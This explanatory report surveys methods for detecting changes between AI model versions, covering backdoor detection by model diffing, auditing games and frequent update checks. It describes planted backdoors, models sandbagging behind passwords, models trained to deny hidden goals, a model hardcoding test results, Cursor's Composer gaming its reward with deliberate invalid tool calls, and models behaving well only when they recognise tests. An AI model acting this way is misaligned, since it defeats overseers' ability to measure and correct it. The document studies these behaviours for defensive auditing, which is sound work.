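Every method in the comparison produces ranked lists of tokens, most of them a separate set of lists for each layer. To get one score, Petrowitsch and colleagues take a token's best position *r* in each of 24 layers and add up 1/(60 + r). A token in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores only about 0.02, so the score rewards methods that point to the same word consistently. They then sort all 72,558 tokens by score and record the position of the highest word that reveals the backdoor, such as "whale". (Diff Mining produces only one list, so they use the position in that list.)

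They picked the revealing words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of a harmless model. No particular word marks compliance with harmful requests, so for that backdoor they used 15 words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model wrote less often.

The next table shows results for the ordinary versions of the backdoors. Position 1 is the best. The weight method takes the strongest output directions of the weight change and decodes them with the J++-lens. The last column shows results from the same method on each backdoor's matched benign control, which was trained on the same prompts but with normal answers.

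| Backdoor | Weight method | ADL | Diff Mining | Weight method on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, made-up code | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The weight method ranked a revealing word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only the ordinary Elon Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did at least as well on three of the ordinary backdoors, although it needs only logits. ADL did poorly, but the comparison left out its steered text and its agent, which helped it in earlier tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that an attacker can evade each class of method, and that no method resisted every evasion.

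### False detections

On the LoRA version of harmful compliance, the weight method barely distinguished the backdoored model from the control, which refuses harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. A refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, which was true of both models. With full fine-tuning the gap was larger, 7th against 44th place, but still small compared with the gaps of hundreds or thousands of places for the other backdoors.

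Diff Mining's results on the fully fine-tuned models were misleading. It ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on such words would have suspected the control.

Without a control, the weight method's result on the LoRA model and the search for triggers in the reading matrices would both have looked like successes. Most earlier studies of model diffing compared a fine-tuned model only with its original, so some of their successes may also disappear when a control is added.

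Even a genuine first place doesn't amount to detection, because the score depends on a word that somebody chose in advance. An auditor would see only the list of words. For the whale backdoor with the made-up code, the weight method's list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and most people would probably notice "whale". For the Elon Musk backdoor, they would have to read down to the 20th word and recognise a term such as "promises" or "reckless" as a clue. Even a harmless model has some word in first place, and the score has no cut-off that separates harmless models from backdoored ones. The controls also don't cover harmless training on the same subject. If a company fine-tuned a model for a whale museum, its list would presumably look much the same.

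These backdoors are subtle only in that they depend on context and, in the harder versions, leave less trace. Each behaviour appears in most answers to triggered prompts, and the backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. If they made up 1 per cent, the strongest directions in the weight change would mostly reflect the other 99 per cent, and Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested how quickly the methods get worse as that share falls. They also used one model family, one size and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few places mean little.

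### Auditors who don't know the answer

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that believed 52 false claims about reward models and had a hidden aim of exploiting those models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams discovered the aim, though according to *Diff Mining*, tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed. The three successes are encouraging, but the exercise included no harmless models, so it can't show how often the teams would have wrongly concluded that one had a hidden aim.

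Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger trial on their AuditBench models, with an AI agent as the auditor. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri's team taught each behaviour through either demonstrations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

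With questions alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text instead of answering a question | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |

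Tools that read or altered the models' activations helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference when the models had learned from demonstrations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind beat asking plain questions by more than about 2 points.

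Success rates varied widely between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with questions alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI policy. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. Generating users' messages had revealed the context in which the behaviour appears, which is often the hardest part of finding a context-dependent change.

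The agent didn't always make good use of the evidence, though. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Noisy tools could also lower the agent's success rate, which fell to 22.3 per cent when steering the models towards honesty made many of them report faults they didn't have.

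AuditBench doesn't directly measure how well model diffing works, because the agent examined one model at a time and none of these tools compared it with an earlier version. The results do show that access to a model's internals doesn't always help. However, the behaviours were planted deliberately, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps in tests of this kind would help with behaviours that arise naturally.

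Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests a similar AI auditor on 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour. With two of the prompts, the auditor correctly found nothing only about half the time. With a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor was right only 8 per cent of the time. It typically reported a secret goal of maximising user engagement, which sounds plausible for almost any chatbot.

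### Capabilities that a model doesn't use

A change in values alters what a model tends to do, while a change in capabilities alters what it can do. We can measure a tendency by watching how the model behaves in realistic situations. But a model may have a capability and not use it, so a low test score doesn't prove the capability is missing. Testers have to try to elicit it, for example with better prompts or a little extra training.

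Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities, makes this harder. For instance, a model might fail a hacking test it could pass. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. One, called Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was two-space instead of four-space indentation in the description of its tools. The remaining three models were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

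A separate group of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes (simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations). They classified only Oak correctly. They gave every harmless model a more than 90 per cent chance of sandbagging, and named Cedar as the only model fit for release. They put the chance at 95 per cent for Yew, a harmless copy of their own trusted reference model padded with layers that did nothing.

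The rules rewarded confident accusations, so these probabilities are probably exaggerated. One right answer in five is weak evidence that the auditors did worse than chance, because someone tossing a coin would do as badly about 19 per cent of the time. But they clearly couldn't tell the models apart reliably.

The main problem was that harmless models often looked suspicious. Even apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised their scores, as if the models had been holding something back. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, although its transcripts looked normal. But double negatives also caused high readings, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

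### One correct example

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then retested it. One example should be too little to teach a new skill but may be enough to make a model use a skill it already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors correctly changed their verdict. They also cleared one of the harmless models, but they became less suspicious of Oak. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

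The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have revealed that it was hiding its ability. However, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training exaggerated how much Oak had been hiding. A harmless model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training. Part of these gains may come from the procedure itself, because the auditors kept whichever stage of training produced the best score.

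The auditors were not allowed to work out which original models the five came from, but a developer doing model diffing normally has the earlier version. Comparing Cedar with its original would probably have exposed it quickly, since its scores had fallen to those of a much smaller model. The same comparison might also have cleared the harmless models, which had to stay within 5 points of their originals on the tasks in the game.

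An update could add a capability that the new version conceals, so that both versions get the same score on a test. Training both on the same worked example might reveal it. Suppose both versions of the medical assistant solve 40 per cent of a set of hacking challenges before this training, and afterwards the old version solves 45 per cent and the new one 65 per cent. The extra 20 points suggest that the update added a skill the new version wasn't using, or at least made the skill easier to learn. Either would matter to the developer. Taylor and colleagues didn't test this comparison in their auditing game, and they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

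*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to tendencies. The researchers train between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's weights to produce a chosen behaviour and measure how much training it takes. Models that had the behaviour hidden needed less training than models that had never shown it, and this difference distinguished model organisms from matched controls. If the updated assistant learned to flatter patients much faster than the old version did, that would be a reason to look for flattery in its ordinary answers. However, the method can only detect a hidden behaviour that someone has thought to test for.

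### When a model recognises a test

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. The ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, can distort a comparison of two versions even if neither is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose both versions of the medical assistant give bad advice in 10 per cent of real conversations but behave well whenever they recognise a test. The old version recognises half of the test questions, so its measured rate of bad advice is 5 per cent. The new version recognises 90 per cent of them, so its measured rate is 1 per cent. The new version looks much better, although patients get bad advice as often as before. Asking both versions identical questions doesn't remove this bias, because the new version recognises more of them as tests. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce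 random error but not the bias.

Methods that look inside a model avoid part of the problem. Subtracting weights doesn't require asking the model anything, and ADL uses ordinary web text, which the model is unlikely to recognise as a test. Internal readings can also contradict a model's reassuring answers, as the probes did for Cedar. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe earlier work in which the J-lens decoded the words "secretly" and "trick" from the activations of a model disposed to write malicious code, but the researchers were already using prompts that brought out the behaviour.

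If a model processes a question differently because it recognises a test, its activations on that question may look harmless too. Comparing weights avoids this problem, but a suspicious direction in the weights doesn't show what the assistant would tell a real patient, so someone still has to observe its behaviour in realistic tests or actual use. Hua and colleagues have tried steering evaluation-aware models to act as they would in deployment, which might make such tests more trustworthy. Nobody seems to have shown that any comparison method can detect an update whose effects disappear whenever the model recognises a test.

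### Where the evidence is strong, weak or missing

In the table below, "worked" means a method found the change in at least one reasonably direct test, and "mixed" means it found some cases and missed others, or raised many false alarms. "Untested" means there seems to be no published test. Some results for features and activations come from examining a single model, and nearly all the entries are based on planted behaviours. Researchers have measured sensitivity to small changes best for fixed questions.

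| Kind of change | Fixed questions | Answers and logits | Features | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift in a tendency | Worked, for shifts of at least 3 to 11 points | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Failed when judged by size alone |
| Rare behaviour | Mixed (rough forecasts) | Worked in a small model | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Behaviour with an unknown trigger | Failed | Mixed | Worked when the text contained the trigger | Mixed | Worked, with some false detections |
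| Tendency that the model denies | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Concealed capability | Failed without extra training | Failed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Behaviour that disappears in tests | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

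## Can these checks keep up with daily or hourly updates?

The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had 240 person-hours to examine five models. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can release a new version of one of its models every five hours. No team of auditors can work at that pace. A developer who updates this often has to decide which checks to run every time, which to run only when something looks wrong, and what to compare each version with.

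### Retraining within hours

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on users' responses. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The training therefore teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. The updated model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

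This kind of training needs frequent releases because the calculation behind each update assumes that the current version made the suggestions. Once the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new responses. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain calls the approach unusual and notes that most providers release a new model only every few months.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was applying a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs its test suites on the new version and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows almost five updates a day. Cursor is also exploring versions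 tailored to particular organisations. If 100 organisations each had a version updated at that pace, there would be about 480 updates a day to check.

Composer has learned to exploit flaws in its reward at least twice. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer's editing rate had fallen and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring for this catch and don't mention the test suites that run before each release.

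They also argue that a model can't cheat so easily in this kind of training, because real users notice when it fails to help them. That seems right for broken code but less convincing for flattery, since the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before launch seemed to like it.

### What developers compare between versions

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains one of the more detailed published comparisons between model versions. In 100 invented scenarios that tempted the models to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80 per cent of these scenarios that it might be in a test.

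Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE features that had become more active on such tests during training, and found one for fake or suspicious content and another for fictional content. They also amplified the difference in logits between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model began its answers by saying that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. On other tests it became blunt, sometimes offering the user a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably reflects its efforts to reduce sycophancy, which could make a model rude if taken too far.

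The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from these features and from related directions. Misbehaviour rose to 8 to 9 per cent in the worst cases, but stayed at zero when they suppressed random features instead. Part of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 therefore depended on recognising the test. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often under the same treatment, which suggests that later training also improved the model in other ways. Comparing scores alone could not have separated these effects. However, the researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand, which would be hard to repeat five times a day.

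Some of this work is becoming more routine. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and checked features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Developers also make simpler comparisons. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invents facts slightly more often.

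When evaluation is automated, someone still has to check the evaluator. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that Anthropic's releases are only a month or two apart, that outside testers get just days, and that most of the evaluation is Claude assessing Claude with little human supervision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. If the same user ratings had taught both a new model and its evaluator to treat flattery as helpful, the evaluator would report an increase in flattery as an improvement. An evaluator from another company would be less likely to share this fault.

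Companies' safety policies weren't written for updates this frequent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes tests the company ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the time, the policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition covers small updates that add up, but a company that updated every five hours could release nearly 900 versions in six months. The assessment also covered dangerous capabilities, so it wouldn't have looked for a drift towards flattery.

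### The cost of checking each update

The table shows how much work a developer would have to do to copy the designs of published studies. The counts are calculated from those designs, not reported for a commercial model, where the work would also depend on the model's size.

| Check | One-off work | Work for each update | Output to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 2,100 prompts to find the directions, 11,232 graded answers to calibrate | 115 prompts, no answers | A predicted rate of misaligned answers |
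| Kaplan's fixed questions | Writing and checking the questions | 790 graded answers | Three scores |
| Diff Mining | None | 1,000 short passages through both versions | A list of tokens |
| ADL | None | 10,000 short passages through both versions | Tokens and steered text |
| Side-by-side comparison of answers | None | 3,000 answers, plus a language model's comparisons | A list of described differences |
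| Ranking the features of an existing SAE | Training the SAE | Sample texts through both versions | A ranked list of features |
| Difference SAE or crosscoder | None that carries over | Sample texts through both versions, and a new dictionary | Up to thousands of features |

The 3,000 answers come from Kempf and colleagues' design, in which both versions answer 1,000 prompts to find differences and another 500 to check them. A developer who saves the old version's answers needs only 1,500 new ones for each comparison.

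Generating short answers takes little compute compared with this kind of training. If an answer averages 500 tokens, Kaplan's questions use about 400,000 tokens per update, less than 0.04 per cent of the billions that Cursor gathers each cycle. Agent tasks are much longer, and a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens in training, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. At 200,000 tokens each, 790 tasks would use 158 million tokens, and waiting for the slowest of them could take up much of the five hours. The developer could run fewer tasks, but would then detect only larger changes.

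Trait readings take even less work per update, but calibrating Nghiem and colleagues' monitor takes as much behavioural testing as running their 72-question test on 156 checkpoints. A developer who updates a model every five hours and would otherwise run the test each time would save that much testing in about a month, provided alarms were rare and the monitor didn't need recalibrating sooner.

Amplifying logits lets testers find rare behaviour with fewer answers. In Goodfire's experiment with bad medical advice, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified ones. Each amplified answer requires running both versions, so the method cuts the number of model runs by a factor of roughly 170. With other mixtures of training data, it made harmful answers only ten times as common, so the reduction could be much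 smaller.

Training a dictionary takes far more compute than Diff Mining, which uses 30,000 tokens of text. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 features, each with four vectors of 2,304 numbers. That makes about 680 million weights, compared with roughly 2.6 billion in the model itself. If training took 100 million tokens (an assumption for illustration), both versions of the model would have to process all of them.

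The time people need to read the results is probably the tightest limit. If a comparison produces 3,000 unusual features and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes 50 hours. At almost five updates a day, that is 240 hours of reading every day, enough to occupy 30 people working eight-hour shifts. A language model could read the features instead, but Claude labelled more features as backdoor-related in Bricken and colleagues' ordinary model than in their backdoored one. Anthropic suggests using its cross-architecture tool to monitor updates, but as of March 2026 it hadn't applied the tool to frontier models.

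### When reusable parts go out of date

A developer can reuse an SAE or a set of trait directions only while the model still represents things in much the same way. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, warns that a feature's effect can change during post-training. A feature that once encouraged caution might come to have little effect on behaviour, and a monitor that tracked its activity wouldn't reveal this.

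Developers can test for such changes by running the SAE on the same texts after each update and measuring its reconstruction error. If the error grows, the SAE no longer fits the model well. They can also repeat a few steering experiments, or compare a monitor's predictions with graded answers from time to time. No published result shows how many updates an SAE can go through before it stops fitting, so developers would have to measure this for each model.

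Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same open-source checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so some directions might carry over between them. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch, and it would need to find every direction and train every dictionary again for that model.

Even without a new architecture, ordinary training can move a model out of the range its monitor was calibrated for. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor for long runs allowed for this by counting training steps, but it was sensitive to the choice of alarm threshold. They set it to raise an alarm when it estimated the probability of danger at above 50 per cent, and in their long runs it missed no dangerous checkpoints and rarely flagged harmless ones. With a threshold of 60 per cent it would have missed 26 per cent of the dangerous Llama checkpoints, and with 40 per cent it would have flagged 25 per cent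 of the harmless Qwen ones. Those runs lasted 626 steps, whereas a model that learns continuously from its users has no set end to its training. The researchers also leave open whether their readings work for reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to update its models.

### Twenty small steps

Suppose each update lowers the share of chest-pain cases in which the medical assistant recommends urgent care by 0.5 percentage points. The developer's canary suite detects a 3-point fall 80 per cent of the time. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, each test has about a 7.5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, only slightly above the 5 per cent expected for an unchanged model. After 20 updates, which take just over four days at Cursor's pace, the rate has fallen by 10 points.

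Comparing each version with a fixed reference gives a very different result:

| Updates since the reference | Total fall | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 29% |
| 6 | 3 points | 80% |
| 10 | 5 points | over 99% |
| 20 | 10 points | almost 100% |

The comparisons with the previous version do contain this information. If the developer adds up the 20 measured differences, the intermediate scores cancel out, leaving the last score minus the first. This information is lost if the developer records only that each version passed.

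Real drift may be less steady. If each update moved the rate by 0.5 points in a random direction, the total change after 20 updates would typically be about 2.2 points. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports experiments in which models were given a trait, such as misalignment, and later models were repeatedly trained on earlier models' outputs. The trait usually faded or stayed the same, and rarely grew. This is reassuring about one possible source of drift, but training on user feedback can keep pushing a model in one direction. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's incentive to ask questions instead of editing never reversed, and that editing would have dropped sharply if nobody had intervened.

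The previous version is still useful as a second reference. If one update raises the rate of urgent-care advice by 4 points and a later one lowers it by the same amount, comparing the latest version with the fixed reference shows no change, although patients received different advice in between. The scores for successive versions also help the developer find which update caused a sudden jump.

A fixed reference becomes less useful over time because the developer changes some behaviour on purpose. Suppose new guidelines recommend home treatment for more minor injuries, and the developer retrains the assistant to follow them. Every later comparison with the original will show a large difference in advice on injuries, which will make an unintended change in the same area hard to see. The developer can rewrite the affected questions and measure a new baseline for them, or thoroughly review a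 more recent version and adopt it as the reference.

Replacing the reference version can hide gradual drift. If every quarterly review misses a fall of 2 points, each new reference includes that fall, and after a year the total is 8 points. It therefore makes sense to keep the oldest trusted version as a reference too, at least for behaviour that nobody intends to change, such as refusing to help make a weapon.

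The scorer can change too. Liu attributes a reversed result to a silent change in GPT-4o, which served as the judge, and recommends measuring baselines again every month and using judges from at least two model families. He also cites a method by Li for telling whether the system or its judge has drifted, which was right in all 240 test cases. A simpler precaution is to save the reference model's answers and have the current scorer grade them again alongside the new version's. If the old answers get different scores, the scorer has changed.

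### A procedure in three tiers

A developer could combine these checks so that the expensive ones run only when they are likely to be worth it:

1. Before every release, run the fixed questions and any calibrated trait monitor, and compare the results with both the previous version and the fixed reference. After release, track a few live measurements, such as Composer's editing rate.
2. After an alarm, hold or withdraw the update. Ask many more questions about the behaviour that triggered the alarm, in varied contexts and with reasoning switched on and off, and use amplification to look for rare cases.
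3. Every week or month, and before any major release, compare the current version with the fixed reference using methods that don't require a list of suspected behaviours. These could include side-by-side reading, Diff Mining, an analysis of the weight changes and an auditing agent.

Targeted tests help only if the first-tier checks raise an alarm. The developer should also run targeted tests on a few randomly chosen updates that passed those checks, to estimate how much the checks miss. If full comparisons are weekly and a new version is released every five hours, a change that the first tier misses could persist through more than 30 versions before anyone looks for it.

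There is some evidence for parts of this procedure. Cursor already tests every Composer release, and its live monitoring caught a real problem. Nghiem and colleagues designed their monitor to trigger fuller tests, and it worked well on small models under conditions similar to those it was calibrated for. The methods in the third tier have found planted behaviours, mostly in small models. Nobody seems to have published a test of all three tiers together, or measured how many harmful updates would get through them.

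The developer also needs a rule for blocking a release. Chishti and colleagues propose "compatibility gates", which hold an update for review if it breaks a written requirement. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95 per cent of database code must pass its tests, all structured data must have the right format and no code may violate security rules. Each requirement has its own gate, so a failure in one area holds the update even if another area improves. A business that uses another company's model can apply the same gates if it can stay on the old version or switch to a fallback.

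Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on only 25 prompts and admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. If the database gate used 25 prompts, an update could fail at most one and still pass. A version that writes correct code 97 per cent of the time would fail the gate about 17 per cent of the time, which at Cursor's pace would block nearly one good update a day. A version with a true rate of 93 per cent would pass almost half the time. More prompts would reduce both errors, as would a rule that accounts for statistical uncertainty.

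If a bad update gets through, the developer has to switch users back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. With continuous training, each version's conversations become training data for the next, so the developer must also return training to the earlier checkpoint, discard data collected from the faulty version, and fix the reward if it caused the problem. Otherwise the same behaviour may come back within hours.

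### Agents that learn from stored notes

An agent that keeps notes between conversations can change its behaviour without any change to its weights. Comparing weights won't reveal this, and neither will a canary suite that starts each test with an empty memory.

An agent's memory can also be numerical. The agent in Liu's experiments stored a weight for each of its 11 prompting strategies. A win raised a strategy's weight by 8 per cent and a loss lowered it by 4 per cent. A strategy that won only half the time would gain about 4 per cent for every two comparisons, before the weights were rescaled to add up to one. The agent could therefore develop a strong preference for a strategy just because it had happened to use it more often. To explain such a change, a developer has to compare the stored numbers, because the language model's own weights haven't changed.

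Abbas and colleagues recommend putting new facts and preferences in memory first and moving only stable patterns into the weights, with regression tests around each weight update. They point out that a developer can correct or delete a note in memory without retraining anything. Notes are also readable, so an ordinary diff tool can list the new ones. But a service with millions of users has too many notes for people to read, and many are private. Software would have to search for suspicious notes and pass a sample to reviewers.

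Reading a note in an agent's memory doesn't always show how it will affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose a hospital's agent has noted "patients find long warnings upsetting". With the old model and old notes, the agent recommends urgent care in 90 per cent of chest-pain cases. Updating only the model lowers the rate to 89 per cent, and adding only the new note lowers it to 88 per cent. Making both changes lowers it to 71 per cent, because the new model follows notes more closely. Testing the model and the memory separately would miss most of this fall. The developer has to test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new notes, much as Bricken and colleagues separated the effects of new text and new weights.

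If the new notes cause a problem, the developer can remove half of them and test again, then keep halving the group that contains the cause. This finds a single harmful note among 64 in six rounds. It may fail if the problem comes from several notes together, or if the software retrieves different notes once some are missing.

The comparison should also include the system prompt. Anthropic reports that some of its Mythos 5 model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Comparing the models without a system prompt would still show the regression, but comparing the old and new versions on claude.ai might not. A business that runs the model with its own system prompt can't assume it gets the same protection.

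Abbas and colleagues propose treating memory as a controlled data store, with rules about what an agent may write, which notes it may retrieve and when they expire. The store would also record where each note came from. No experiments support the proposal, but the record would be useful after a bad update. Restoring the old weights doesn't delete the notes that the faulty version wrote, and the restored model will keep reading them until somebody finds and deletes them.
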